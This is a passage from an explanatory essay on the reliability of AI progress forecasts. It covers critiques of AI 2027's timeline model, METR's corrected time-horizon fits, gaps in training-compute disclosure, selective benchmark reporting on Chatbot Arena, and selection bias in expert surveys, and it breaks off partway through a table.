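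One of the forecast's two methods extended a trend in time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete with a given probability, measured by how long the task takes a human. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, had measured time horizons for software tasks. The forecasters extended the trend from a horizon of 15 minutes at 80% reliability to the level they thought a superhuman coder would need. Eli Lifland put this level at ten years and Nikola Jurkovic at 1.5 months.

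Each gave about 40% probability to exponential growth, in which every doubling takes the same time, and another 40% to a "superexponential" curve, in which each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. On 19 June 2025, a computational physicist who writes as titotal published *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*, which objected most strongly to this second curve. The write-up described it in a sentence without an equation, so titotal worked one out. If the first doubling takes T₀ months, then n doublings take

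t = T₀(1 − 0.9ⁿ)/0.1

The forecasters' best guess for T₀ was 4.5 months. As n grows, 0.9ⁿ approaches zero and t approaches 45 months, so the horizon becomes infinite in under four years. For 2030, the equation gives a time horizon of −2542 − 11372i, which is a complex number and can't be a length of time.

The table shows how long the curve takes to reach each forecaster's level, counting 2,000 working hours in a year. It leaves out the model's later adjustments, such as the speed-up from AI helping with AI research.

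| Each doubling is shorter by | Months to a 1.5-month horizon | Months to a ten-year horizon | Months to an infinite horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% (exponential) | 45 | 73 | Never |
| 5% | 36 | 51 | 90 |
| 10% | 29 | 37 | 45 |
| 15% | 24 | 28 | 30 |

Lifland's ten-year level is 80 times Jurkovic's, but the 10% curve reaches it only eight months after reaching Jurkovic's. The choice of 10% matters more, since a 5% curve reaches the ten-year level 14 months later than the 10% curve. The forecasters ran many simulations with varying inputs to reflect their uncertainty, but kept the 10% fixed in every one.

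METR's measurement of the starting horizon had much less influence on the forecast's early dates than a reader would assume. When a Reddit user changed the starting horizon from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds, which is 60 billion times shorter, the median arrival date for a superhuman coder was 2035, but the single most likely date was still in the middle of 2026.

titotal accepted that a curve that eventually breaks down can still be a good approximation for a few years, and that the model switched to another method once the horizon passed a certain level. But the forecasters then needed evidence for this particular curve. They had argued that going from one-week tasks to one-year tasks might be half as hard as going from one-hour tasks to one-week tasks, because the longer tasks need few extra skills. Each step is about six doublings, and 0.9⁶ is 0.53, so the argument matches the curve. titotal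 doubted the premise, since language models learn from examples and there are far more tutorials for short tasks than for year-long projects.

Another of the forecasters' arguments for accelerating growth in fact implied that growth was slower than it looked. They had noted that companies used to wait longer to release a finished model, perhaps seven months for GPT-4 compared with one month for a recent model. If analysts date models by when they were finished, the older ones move back further than the newer ones, which spreads the same progress over more time. Lifland agreed to remove the argument.

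Lifland also checked titotal's draft for factual errors. On 8 June, after titotal had written most of the critique, Lifland had released an updated model that allowed for uncertainty in the 10%. titotal thought most of the objections still applied, including the complaint that the write-up misrepresented parts of the code.

The forecasters first answered in a comment and published a full reply later that year. A copy on the forum LessWrong, *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines*, rejects most of the criticisms and the verdict that the model was bad. But AI Futures Project's *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* concedes that the original model had important limitations and "a few outright errors". Fixing the problems found by titotal and another critic, Peter Johnson, moved the median date for a superhuman coder from August 2027 to November 2029.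 This roughly doubled the wait after the scenario's publication, from 28 months to 55.

This change applies to the time-horizon method with Lifland's inputs. The forecasters preferred their other method, which started from benchmark scores and estimated the remaining gaps in ability. No author's median date for superintelligence was 2027 either, so the correction weakened the case for the scenario without refuting it. The AI Futures Project argued that even a flawed model combined with intuition is better than intuition alone. At the end of 2025, it released a new AI Futures Model, which put full automation of coding some years later than the original models had. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) mentions that a METR researcher has since published a simplified version.

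AI 2027's authors said that hundreds of people had reviewed the text before publication, though some had seen only parts of it. Having many reviewers of the text gives little assurance about the code. *The practical value of flawed models* is by someone who had experimented with the simulation before titotal's critique appeared. Its author had been suspicious enough of the superexponential curve to set its probability to about zero, but had missed how strange it was. titotal found the problem by writing out the equation and calculating a value for 2030.

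### METR's corrected time horizons

METR's own measurements also depend on a fitted curve. METR gives each AI model about 230 tasks and records how often it succeeds. It then estimates the probability of success on a task that takes a person time t:

p = 1/(1 + (t/h)^β)

The horizon h is the task length at which the probability of success, p, is 50%, and the slope β determines how quickly p falls as tasks get longer. METR's program was supposed to choose the h and β that best fitted the results. But it also used a common technique called regularization, which subtracted a penalty that grew with β² and made the curves too flat.

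A flatter curve raises the estimated horizons of strong models because they pass most of the tasks in the suite, so their curves reach 50% beyond most of the data. Suppose a model succeeds on 80% of three-hour tasks. Flattening its curve by lowering β from 1.2 to 1.0 raises its estimated horizon from 9.5 hours to 12. For weak models, most of the data comes from tasks longer than the horizon, so a flatter curve usually lowers the estimate.

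METR corrected the program on 3 March 2026. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) reports that the correction lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20% and affected earlier models less. A horizon published as 15 hours could therefore have fallen to 12. The mistake had inflated recent values most, so it had also made recent progress look faster than it was.

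METR names Alexander Barry as the author of this explanation. He gives the faulty formula and shows the old and new horizons for every model, but does not say who noticed the mistake or how. In the dated log in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR says only that it corrected the mistake. Outsiders could have found it, since the code and data were public and several people had analysed them. But METR's own staff could equally have found it, so the correction is weak evidence that public code leads outsiders to find mistakes.

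Barry then tested other choices that METR could reasonably have made, using Claude Opus 4.6, the model with the longest horizon at the time.

| Analysis | 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|
| Corrected method | 12 hours |
| Failures on tasks under 15 minutes changed to successes | 9 hours |
| Adjusted for errors in the estimated task lengths | 7 hours 38 minutes |
| Private tasks only | 7 hours 11 minutes |
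| Private tasks only, with the same adjustment | 5 hours 20 minutes |

The second row shows that Claude Opus 4.6 would have had a shorter horizon if it had done better on the easiest tasks. A few failures on very short tasks flatten the fitted curve, so it reaches 50% at a longer task length. Barry also found that giving all models the same slope predicted results on unseen tasks better than METR's method of fitting a separate slope for each model.

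All of these choices affect the result more than the 20% mistake did. The adjustment for task length is particularly uncertain, and Barry could not rule out any reduction between zero and 60%. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reports measured human completion times for only 5 of the 31 tasks lasting eight hours or more, and METR estimated the rest. A reviewer could improve the horizon estimates for the strongest models more by timing people on some of those 26 tasks than by checking the code again.

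In METR's *Time horizon limitations*, published in January 2026, one of the original study's main authors had already warned that many people overstated how precise the measurements were.

### Other analyses of METR's data

*METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, posted on LessWrong, used METR's public results to compare four shapes for the growth of AI ability over time. The four shapes fitted the past almost equally well but gave very different forecasts. Its author also found that tasks of the same length vary widely in difficulty for AI. A task one standard deviation harder than average is as hard as an average task 4.7 times as long.

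Tasks of the same length vary in difficulty, and this affects the 80% horizon. A model might succeed 80% of the time on a task of average difficulty but much less often on a randomly chosen task of the same length, because the hardest tasks pull the average down. In this analysis, the horizon for tasks of average difficulty was about ten times longer than the horizon for randomly chosen tasks. The author first wrote that METR's figure was close to the longer horizon. METR researchers replied that it was closer to the shorter one, and the author withdrew the claim, added more data and updated the post.

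Readers reviewed the comments too. Barry, a statistician who does some work with METR, had built a similar model and commented that his 80% horizons were half as long as METR's. A reader looked at his chart and asked whether he meant twice as long. He did, and he corrected the comment.

In *Notes on the long tasks METR paper*, a contributor to METR's task collection reran METR's code on different subsets of tasks. With only the fully private tasks and two smaller sets, the forecast date for an AI that can do month-long tasks stayed similar, but the error bars were much wider. When the two smaller sets were also removed, the 80% interval for that date ran from early 2026 to mid-2047. *How to game the METR plot* points out, using the same public data, that only 14 tasks lasted between one and four hours, the range in which the leading models' horizons fell in 2025.

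These critics could quantify their objections because METR had released task-level results. Besiroglu and colleagues first had to recover data by measuring the colours of dots in a chart.

### Who chooses the reviewer and who has to reply

All three models had well-known authors and many interested readers. For less prominent work, whether anybody reviews it can depend on the arrangements.

| Route | Who chooses the reviewer | Who has to reply | What happens to the old version |
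|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts' wiki | Nobody; critics come forward | Nobody, but pages should mention open disagreements | An editor changes the page, and the footer shows who last did so and when |
| Commissioned public review | The organisation behind the report | Nobody, though authors often do | The report and reviews stay online |
| The Unjournal | One of its evaluation managers | Nobody; authors receive an invitation | The evaluation stays public and refers to a particular version |
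| Forum critique | The critic | Nobody | Both sides can edit their own posts |
| Error bounty | The critic | Whoever offered the money | It depends on where the work appeared |
| Journal | An editor | The authors, if they want to publish | It stays, and corrections appear separately |

AI Impacts organises its wiki into pages on particular questions or bodies of evidence, so a critic can object to one page without reviewing a whole report. According to its footer, the page describing the project and its policy of continuous revision has not changed since October 2022. A wiki can only stay current if somebody has time to edit it, and readers can't tell whether anyone has scrutinised an old page.

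Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation now called Coefficient Giving, asked outside experts to review some of its staff's reports and published the reviews. In 2021, it did this for Joe Carlsmith's report on whether power-seeking AI could cause an existential catastrophe. The reviewers' estimates of the risk by 2070 ranged from far below 1% to more than 75%. Carlsmith later raised his own estimate from about 5% to over 10% in a dated note that left the original figure in place. The published reviews showed readers how much the experts disagreed, which a single decision to accept or reject the report would have hidden. But Open Philanthropy employed Carlsmith and also chose the reviewers, so it could have left out the harshest critics.

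The Unjournal pays researchers to evaluate work that is already public, mostly in economics and related fields, and publishes their reports and ratings. Evaluators receive several hundred dollars each, which is reasonable pay for a day's reading. Reconstructing a dataset from a chart or working through unfamiliar simulation code can take much longer.

Error bounties pay critics for the mistakes they find. The AI Futures Project offered money for mistakes in AI 2027, and a project at the University of Bern pays people to look for errors in published psychology papers. Bounties work best for errors that both sides can recognise, such as a program that averages numbers it should add. Objections to an assumption are much harder to price, such as the objection that nobody has a good reason to expect a 10% reduction per doubling. Unless there is an independent judge, the person offering the bounty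 also decides whether the critic is right.

### Forum review compared with journal review

Forum review is usually much faster than journal review. titotal's critique appeared 11 weeks after AI 2027, and the main cause of the Chinchilla error was public about a month after the replication. Journal review can take longer than that to begin. But the delay also includes the time before a critic starts work. The Chinchilla formula had been in use for two years before Besiroglu and colleagues published their check.

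Formal peer review does not guarantee that a reviewer has tested the code either. The Chinchilla paper passed review at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, and won an award there. Reviewers at conferences and journals rarely have time to refit a model, even when they have the data. They are better at judging whether a result is new and whether a paper deals with earlier work. *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (Pearce and Song, 2024), published in a reviewed journal, answered a question of this kind by explaining why Chinchilla had contradicted an earlier scaling law. The earlier team had worked with small models and left out the parameters that represent words.

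Editors choose reviewers for their expertise, whereas anyone can post a forum critique. titotal had no special expertise in AI and said so, but knew computational modelling, which was more relevant to finding an infinity in an equation. An editor looking for AI researchers might not have considered titotal, a physicist. But few readers can tell a strong technical objection from a weak one in a critique almost as long as the document it criticises. The exchange about METR's 80% horizons was reliable largely because a statistician and METR's own researchers took part.

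Reviewers are not fully independent in either setting. Epoch AI had relied on the law it was checking, so its staff had a strong reason to find errors but also a stake in the outcome of the correction. Barry worked with METR. Lifland read titotal's draft, which helped prevent factual mistakes but could have softened the criticism. Journal reviewers may be an author's rivals or friends, and readers usually can't find out because the reviewers are anonymous. A forum critic's connections are often easier to discover, unless the critic is pseudonymous, as titotal is.

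Popularity affects forum review most of all. titotal had planned to ignore AI 2027 and wait for its predictions to fail, but examined it because it kept spreading. Almost a million people had visited its website in the first weeks. A forecasting model with a few hundred readers could contain the same equation for years without anyone calculating its value for 2030.

Votes then influence which critiques people read. titotal's critique scored 286 on the Effective Altruism Forum, which shows that readers liked it or thought it important, but not that they had run the code. *Analyzing a critique of the AI 2027 timeline forecasts* praised the critique's substance but said it sometimes demanded too close a match with past data, and objected to the word "bad" in the critique's title. That word probably attracts readers, and it also encourages them to take sides before they reach the equations. METR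 announced its correction in a thread on X and a one-line entry in its log, so a forecaster who had copied the old horizons in February could easily have missed it.

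## How missing and selectively reported evidence biases trends

Reviewers can check only published numbers. If developers withhold the figures for their largest models, or publish only their best test scores, a forecaster can apply a sound method to accurate data and still get the wrong trend.

### When a gap changes the growth rate

A value is missing at random if the reason for the gap has nothing to do with the value. Suppose a computer fault deletes half of the compute figures in a database. A growth rate calculated from the rest will be less precise, but about as likely to be too high as too low. Gaps do more harm when figures are missing because they are large, as happens if developers hide their largest training runs from competitors. Collecting more of the smaller, disclosed figures doesn't fill these gaps.

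Suppose the largest training run of one year uses 10²⁴ FLOP and the largest run two years later uses 10²⁶ FLOP, so frontier compute has grown tenfold a year. But the developer of the second model does not disclose its compute, and the largest disclosed run of that year used 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The measured growth is therefore only fivefold a year. A forecaster who extends the measured trend for two more years will expect a run of 6.25 × 10²⁶ FLOP, while the true trend leads to 10²⁸ FLOP, 16 times as much.

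If g is the true annual growth and T the number of years, then

measured growth = g × (s_end / s_start)^(1/T)

where s is the largest disclosed run as a share of the largest actual run. In the example, 10 × (0.25/1)^(1/2) = 5. If s had been 0.25 in both years, the forecaster would have found the correct tenfold growth, although both points on the chart would have been four times too low. The growth rate is wrong only if secrecy changes. The length of the period matters too. Over ten years, the same drop in s from 1 to 0.25 would lower the measured growth from 10-fold to only 8.7-fold.

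The error can carry over into estimates of algorithmic progress, the gain from better training methods. Suppose test scores improve as fast as they would if compute grew 30-fold a year and training methods stayed the same. If compute actually grows tenfold a year, better methods account for the remaining factor of three. A forecaster who believes compute grows only fivefold will attribute a factor of six to better methods.

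### What Epoch AI's database covers

On 13 June 2026, Epoch AI's database held 3,545 models. In a coverage statement, its staff describe how thorough they think the collection is for different periods and fields.

| Field and period | Models | Epoch AI's description of coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Language, since 2018 | 1,801 | Most thorough, with a lag for the newest models |
| Vision, since 2018 | 536 | Most thorough, with a lag for the newest models |
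| Language, 2010–2018 | 131 | Fair |
| Vision, 2010–2018 | 152 | Fair |
| All fields, before 2010 | 215 | Quite sparse |

Coverage of specialised fields such as audio generation is probably worse. For the years before 2010, the collectors relied on textbooks and reviews and did not search systematically.

The numbers include only the models the collectors found. Nobody knows how many they missed, so the statement gives descriptions and no percentages. The count of language and vision models rises from 283 in the middle period to 2,337 since 2018, but some of this rise probably comes from more thorough searching, so a forecaster who used the count to measure the field's growth would overestimate it.

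Coverage also differs by type of information. Epoch AI's records give a country for 98% of models, a parameter count for 64%, a training compute figure for 38%, the type of chip for 32%, the training time for 15% and the training cost for 6%.

The country field is filled in for 98% of the models in the database, but this figure does not measure how well the database covers each country. The field would still be almost full if the collectors had missed most models documented only in Chinese or Korean. The coverage statement has no breakdown by country or documentation language, so differences in national model counts could partly reflect where the collectors looked.

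Trends calculated from the same database can disagree when each variable is missing for different models. Epoch AI found that chip speed grew 1.41-fold a year, the number of chips 1.69-fold and training time 1.53-fold. Together these determine training compute, and their growth rates multiply to 3.6-fold a year, but training compute itself grew 4.2-fold. Epoch AI attributes the difference to the different gaps in each variable. When it used only models with all three values, the product was 4.3-fold. Over five years, forecasts based on annual growth of 3.6-fold and 4.2-fold would differ by about a factor of two.

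### Which developers disclose their compute

The gaps in compute data are concentrated among closed AI systems. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (2026) examined 62 systems and found compute estimates for all 35 open-weight systems, whose parameters anyone can download, but for only 8 of the 27 closed ones. METR had measured time horizons for 26 systems, all closed. Only seven systems had both a compute estimate and a time horizon.

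Anyone who wants to predict time horizons from compute has seven data points, none of them for open-weight models. A line through those points can't show whether compute, better algorithms or a change in testing caused the improvement, even if it looks smooth. Comparisons between open and closed models could also be biased, because the eight closed systems with estimates may be unusual.

Disclosure has also changed over time, which biases growth rates. According to *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026), many frontier companies stopped disclosing their pre-training compute in 2024. The EU's AI Act now requires some disclosure, but the figures that companies give regulators may never reach a public database. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) raises a similar concern that some researchers may be more willing or able than others to report their hardware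 in papers.

If the largest disclosed training run stays the same size for a year, developers may have hidden larger runs, or they may not have attempted any. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* gives reasons to take the second possibility seriously. The big companies were putting a lot of compute into experiments and more efficient training methods, and Grok 4, which xAI had trained on more data than any earlier model, did not seem markedly better than smaller rivals. A forecaster who adjusts the record upwards to allow for hidden runs could therefore introduce an error.

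Missing values can also make growth look too fast. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) counts 70 notable base models in 2023, of which 44 had known compute. Since 2010, the number of notable base models had grown by 12% a year, and the number with known compute by 18%. Extending these trends to 2030 gives 155 notable base models and 140 with known compute. Epoch AI considered this difference small because its conservative and aggressive scenarios for that year range from 68 to 310 models.

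The two trends can't both continue for long, because by about 2032 there would be more models with known compute than models in total. The comparison also covers only how many models lack compute figures, not how large they are. If many of the 26 models without figures in 2023 were among the largest, leaving them out would affect the count of models above a high threshold much more than the total.

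### Scores that developers report for their own models

Some evidence suggests that developers rarely exaggerate results for their own models outright. Epoch AI tested one model from each of eight developers on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions, and compared its scores with the published ones.

| Model | Published score | Epoch AI's score | Difference | Standard error |
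|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 85.7 | 84.5 | +1.2 | 2.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 74.9 | 73.2 | +1.7 | 3.2 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 71.5 | 71.7 | −0.2 | 3.2 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 69.8 | 67.0 | +2.8 | 2.8 |
| Grok 4 | 87.5 | 87.0 | +0.5 | 2.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86.4 | 84.8 | +1.6 | 2.6 |
| Qwen 3 | 71.1 | 70.7 | +0.4 | 2.7 |
| Mistral Large | 48.6 | 51.3 | −2.7 | 2.7 |

None of the differences was statistically significant, and Epoch AI concluded that systematic overstatement is rare. Mistral had not reported a GPQA score for its model, so the staff used a third-party result that the company had endorsed.

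The test could miss moderate exaggeration. Its standard error is 2.7 points, so it flags a published score only if the score differs from Epoch AI's by more than 5.3 points. Six of the seven scores that developers reported themselves were higher than Epoch AI's, and the seven averaged 1.1 points higher. If errors in both directions were equally likely, at least six of seven scores would be too high about 6% of the time. This is weak evidence of a small upward bias, and a constant bias of one point would hardly affect a trend.

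The sample was also small and included only the best-performing model that Epoch AI had tested from each developer. Elsewhere, Epoch AI reports a much larger gap. Anthropic claimed 65% on GPQA Diamond for the version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet it released in October 2024, while Epoch AI's average over 16 runs was 55%, with a standard error of three points. Epoch AI's staff think different test settings caused the gap but could not identify which ones, because testers often don't report the prompt and temperature they used.

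Comparing published scores can't reveal the ones a developer decided not to publish. A developer could run ten benchmarks and accurately report only the five on which its model did best. A forecaster who pooled such announcements would overestimate how broadly models had improved.

### Private testing on Chatbot Arena

Developers can also choose which model to release after seeing the scores. On the website Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, users enter a prompt, see answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. The operators convert the votes into scores with the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical method that estimates skill from contests between pairs. A model that leads another by 100 points should win about 64% of their contests.

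*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) analysed two million contests involving 243 models from 42 providers. It found that Meta had tested 27 private variants shortly before releasing Llama 4, or 43 including those on Arena's vision leaderboard. Google had tested ten, and the paper found no private tests by academic laboratories. Developers did not have to publish the scores of the variants they rejected.

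Several of the researchers work at Cohere, whose models compete on the site. They began the study after noticing that users saw one of Cohere's models less often than its proprietary rivals. Their stake in the result is a reason to check the claims carefully, though they also have practical experience of the submission process.

"The Leaderboard Illusion" estimated that OpenAI had received 20.4% of Chatbot Arena's data and Google 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models together had received 29.7%. A single OpenAI or Google model appeared in up to 34% of a day's contests, compared with a maximum of 3.3% for Reka, a startup. The site's operators had almost stopped showing 205 of the 243 models, although they officially listed only 47 as retired.

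Access to Arena data can be valuable for training. When Singh and colleagues raised its share of a model's fine-tuning data from zero to 70%, the model's win rate on a test called ArenaHard rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. Arena objected that ArenaHard has only 500 fixed prompts and uses a language model as the judge, so the gain doesn't show what would happen with human voters. The objection is fair, but Singh and colleagues report a 98.6% correlation between ArenaHard's rankings and those from human voters. The additional data helped little on other tasks, which suggests that the model mostly learned what Arena's users like.

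The operators also denied favouritism. They said that their policy on unreleased models had been public since March 2024, that any provider could submit variants if there was capacity, and that open models accounted for 40.9% of the site's activity rather than 8.8%. The last two figures differ mainly because of how "open" is defined. Singh and colleagues estimate 8.9% for fully open-source models and 29.7% for open-weight ones, or 38.6% together.

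In an early response, Arena stressed that it published scores only for models that developers released. The software developer Simon Willison was disappointed because he thought this did not address the paper's point. The rule does not prevent selection if a developer uses the scores to decide which variant to release.

### Why the best of several scores is too high

Suppose a model's true score is 1,200, and a test gives either 1,190 or 1,210 with equal probability. A developer who tests two identical copies and keeps the higher score will get 1,190 only if both results are low, which happens a quarter of the time. The average score is then 0.25 × 1,190 + 0.75 × 1,210 = 1,205, which is five points higher than with one test, even though the model is the same.

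The table gives the average gain when errors follow a normal distribution and the variants are equally good.

| Variants tested | Gain if the standard error is 5 points | Gain if it is 10 points |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 3 | 6 |
| 10 | 8 | 15 |
| 27 | 10 | 20 |
| 50 | 11 | 22 |

Singh and colleagues tried this on the real site by submitting two identical copies of Cohere's model Aya-Vision-8B. One scored 1,069 and the other 1,052, with four other models in between. Arena correctly replied that the difference was noise, since the margins of error overlapped. Two identical copies with standard errors of about ten points will differ by 11 points on average. But a developer who could discard the lower score would still have ranked above four more models because of that noise.

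The size of the effect is more uncertain. Singh and colleagues simulated it and reported a gain of about 100 points from ten variants in their summary, but about 50 points from 20 variants in their main text. Arena objected that they had chosen the spread of the simulated scores arbitrarily. It estimated a gain of 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, shrinking to zero as new votes came in.

Picking the best of 20 variants would yield a 50-point gain only if their scores had a standard deviation of about 27 points, so most of the spread would have to come from real differences between the variants. Such a gain would persist as new votes came in, and Arena argues that helping developers find their best model is useful. But the gain would be in how much Arena's users prefer the model, which a forecaster can't simply treat as a gain in general ability.

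Variants gain less from selection on a fixed benchmark because they answer the same questions and tend to make the same mistakes. If their scores have correlation ρ, the gains in the table shrink by a factor of √(1 − ρ). Yang and Chen (2026), in *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, show that the choice of correlation matters. For five variants of a Qwen model, the correlation was about 0.90 across individual questions but 0.46 for the average of the two tests that determined the score. The smaller test had 9% of the questions but accounted for 91% of the random variation in that average. With 27 variants, the gain is about 1.5 standard errors at a correlation of 0.46 and 0.6 at a correlation of 0.90.

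As with undisclosed compute, selective reporting biases a trend if the practice changes over time. Suppose developers test one variant in the first year and 27 in the second, and report only the best score each year. If each score has a standard error of ten points, the reported scores will rise by about 20 points even if the models do not improve.

Arena has since changed some of its rules. In its reply, it promised that if more than ten variants of a model had been in testing at once, it would label the model's score "provisional" until the model had 2,000 new votes after release. Under the policy LMArena (2025) published in September, every score based on pre-release votes stays preliminary until the model has enough new votes, and a public list names the retired models. High-scoring models still appeared more often at that time. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*,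 the current policy, typically gives public models an equal chance of appearing. Developers who want a score listed before release must also confirm in writing that the tested model is identical to the one they will release.

New votes reduce the inflation but may not remove it immediately. If Arena combined 3,000 votes from before release with 3,000 new ones, a 20-point inflation would fall to about 10 points. Singh and colleagues recommended publishing every score permanently and limiting the number of private variants, for example to three at a time. Arena's current rules include neither measure. Developers can still withdraw an anonymous model, and Arena shares conversation data from private tests with them, so developers who test more variants also get more data.

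### Correcting for what is missing

A coverage statement can warn forecasters about gaps only if they see it when they use the data. Epoch AI's chart tool plots only models that have estimates, so the undisclosed run in the worked example would leave no visible gap. A note beside the chart giving the share of recent closed models with compute estimates would help more than the 38% figure for the whole database. Forecasters could then see that the measured growth might be too low, though not by how much.

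Targeted searches can supply some of the missing values, and researchers don't need to investigate all 2,302 models without compute figures to correct the measured growth of the frontier. In the worked example, one good estimate for the largest model would bring measured growth close to tenfold, while 100 more estimates for smaller models would leave it at fivefold. To count models above a threshold, researchers should instead start with those that could plausibly exceed it.

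If developers have published almost nothing about a model, the estimate of its training compute may have to come from its test scores. Epoch AI warns against using such estimates to study how scores depend on compute, because they already assume a relationship between the two. Forecasters can exclude them using the provenance field for the estimation method, but this also removes some of the closed models that the search was supposed to add.

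In a 2024 study, Epoch AI found that the compute used for frontier models had grown 4.2-fold a year since about 2018 if it excluded two game-playing systems, AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero, and 3.3-fold a year if it included them. Epoch had good reasons to exclude them, since most of the systems' compute went into simulating games. But if two very large models can change the result this much, a few undisclosed ones could too.

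*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) used a website's estimates for large proprietary models and then repeated the analysis without those models. Greater scale was still the main source of progress at the frontier, so the result doesn't depend on the accuracy of the estimates. However, the excluded models were the ones whose true values were most in doubt.

Yang and Chen calculate how many hidden variants a developer could have tested before a published lead might be due to chance. One leading model's advantage on the Open LLM Leaderboard became doubtful with only three hidden variants, while another's survived every adjustment they tried. Of 394 leads between neighbouring models, 391 were too small to be statistically convincing even without hidden testing, so forecasters should usually treat neighbouring ranks as ties. Trends over several years are less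 vulnerable because they depend on much larger differences.

Bounds show the range of results that the missing values allow. In the worked example, the largest run used at least 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, because a developer disclosed a run of that size. Hardware can provide an upper limit. Suppose the secretive developer had at most 100,000 chips, each with a peak speed of 10¹⁵ operations per second, and ran them for 60 days at 40% utilisation. Its run could then have used at most about 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

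| Treatment of the undisclosed run | Largest run (FLOP) | Annual growth |
|---|---|---|
| Leave it out | 2.5 × 10²⁵ | 5-fold |
| Use the disclosed run and the hardware limit as bounds | 2.5 × 10²⁵ to 2 × 10²⁶ | 5-fold to 14-fold |
| Estimate 10²⁶ from test scores, within a factor of three | 3.3 × 10²⁵ to 3 × 10²⁶ | 6-fold to 17-fold |
| Combine the test scores with the hardware limit | 3.3 × 10²⁵ to 2 × 10²⁶ | 6-fold to 14-fold |

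The last three ranges include the true tenfold growth, but they are wide. Better information about the developer's chips would narrow them more than a longer list of small models would. Counts are simpler to bound. Among the 62 systems in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, 19 had no compute estimate, so a count of systems known to exceed 10²⁵ FLOP could be too low by up to 19.

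## How unequal participation biases collective forecasts

The people who contribute to an aggregate forecast rarely form a balanced group. Three problems can distort the result: some kinds of people join more often than others, some members count for more than others, and forecasters copy one another. Each problem needs its own remedy. Adding more forecasters from the same narrow group won't make it more representative, and even a representative group will do badly if everyone repeats the first number they saw.

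### Who made the early predictions

In *How We're Predicting AI* (2012), Armstrong and Sotala analysed 95 predictions of when AI would arrive. Two researchers had gathered them for the nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), then called the Singularity Institute. Nearly all the predictions were public statements, so the collection mostly left out people who had kept their views to themselves. It included a date of 2207 that Armstrong had given in 2007, though he wrote in *ai timeline prediction data* that he no longer stood by it.

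The best-known finding of Armstrong and Sotala (2012) was that experts' predictions looked like everyone else's. Grace (2016, *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*) noticed that the public spreadsheet had no column identifying experts. Armstrong and Sotala had apparently used a column recording how each person reached a prediction, and had counted the 62 entries marked "expert authority" as expert predictions and the other 33 as non-expert predictions. Ray Kurzweil, Rodney Brooks and three others appeared in both groups. Armstrong and Sotala accepted the correction, and Armstrong then sorted the predictions by the predictor's field.

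| Group | Predicted AI in 10–25 years | Predicted AI in more than 75 years |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |

AI Impacts cleaned the data further by removing duplicates, survey averages listed as one person's opinion, and repeat predictions by the same person within ten years. Its *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* describes the remaining entries, which number about 65. For statements since 2000, the median date was 2033 among 13 AGI researchers, 2051 among 16 other AI researchers, about 2030 among six futurists, and 2101 among six other people.

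With gaps this wide, a change in who participates can move an aggregate forecast even if nobody changes their mind. The weighted average of the median forecasts from AGI researchers and other AI researchers is 2042 if the two groups have equal weight, and 2049 if AGI researchers have only a tenth of the weight.

The gap may come from selection. AI Impacts' *Selection bias from optimistic experts* argues that people who expect rapid progress are more likely to enter the field, and more likely still to work on AGI. They then make most of the predictions, including 29 of the 41 statements since 2000. But AGI researchers might also expect AI sooner because they know more about it. AI Impacts' *Why do AGI researchers expect AI so soon?* concluded that the shape of the predictions could not settle the matter, because selection, expertise and the habit of underestimating how long projects take would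 all produce similar curves. Adding two decades to every AGI researcher's date would therefore assume that selection explains the gap.

Public statements are also a selective sample, since people with surprising views have more reason to announce them. AI Impacts compared seven surveys with public statements by similar people. About half of the surveys gave dates roughly a decade later than the statements, and the rest gave about the same dates. The groups were small and only roughly matched.

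### Who answers a survey

Surveys can reach researchers who would never publish a prediction. AI Impacts has run four surveys of people who publish in leading AI conferences and journals, asking them when machines will be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers.

| Survey | Respondents | Response rate | Date with a 50% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 738 | 17% | 2060 |
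| 2023 | 2,778 | 15% | 2047 |
| 2024 | 1,580 | 10% | 2042 |

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues) gives the 2022 and 2023 figures. For 2024, Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports that 19,874 invitations drew 2,052 replies, including some from people AI Impacts had invited by mistake and later excluded.

Response rates this low make a large non-response bias possible, which arises when the people who don't reply have different opinions from those who do. In 2023, respondents gave an average probability of 50% that machines would reach the milestone by 2047. The average for everyone contacted depends mostly on the 85% who didn't reply. If they would have said 40%, the overall average would be 41.5%.

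Grace and colleagues tried to keep people's opinions from affecting whether they replied. Their invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress". They offered $50 for a survey that took about 16 minutes, after a pilot in which the paid group replied much more often than the unpaid one. They also sent at least four reminders. However, the invitation did show the organisers' affiliations. In the discussion *2022 ai expert survey results*, a reader had asked whether MIRI's logo on the earlier survey had attracted a particular kind of respondent, and was told that nobody had data on selection bias.

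For the 2023 survey, Grace and colleagues collected some. They looked up public information on 369 people who had responded and 589 who hadn't.

| Group | Participation | Difference in opinion |
|---|---|---|
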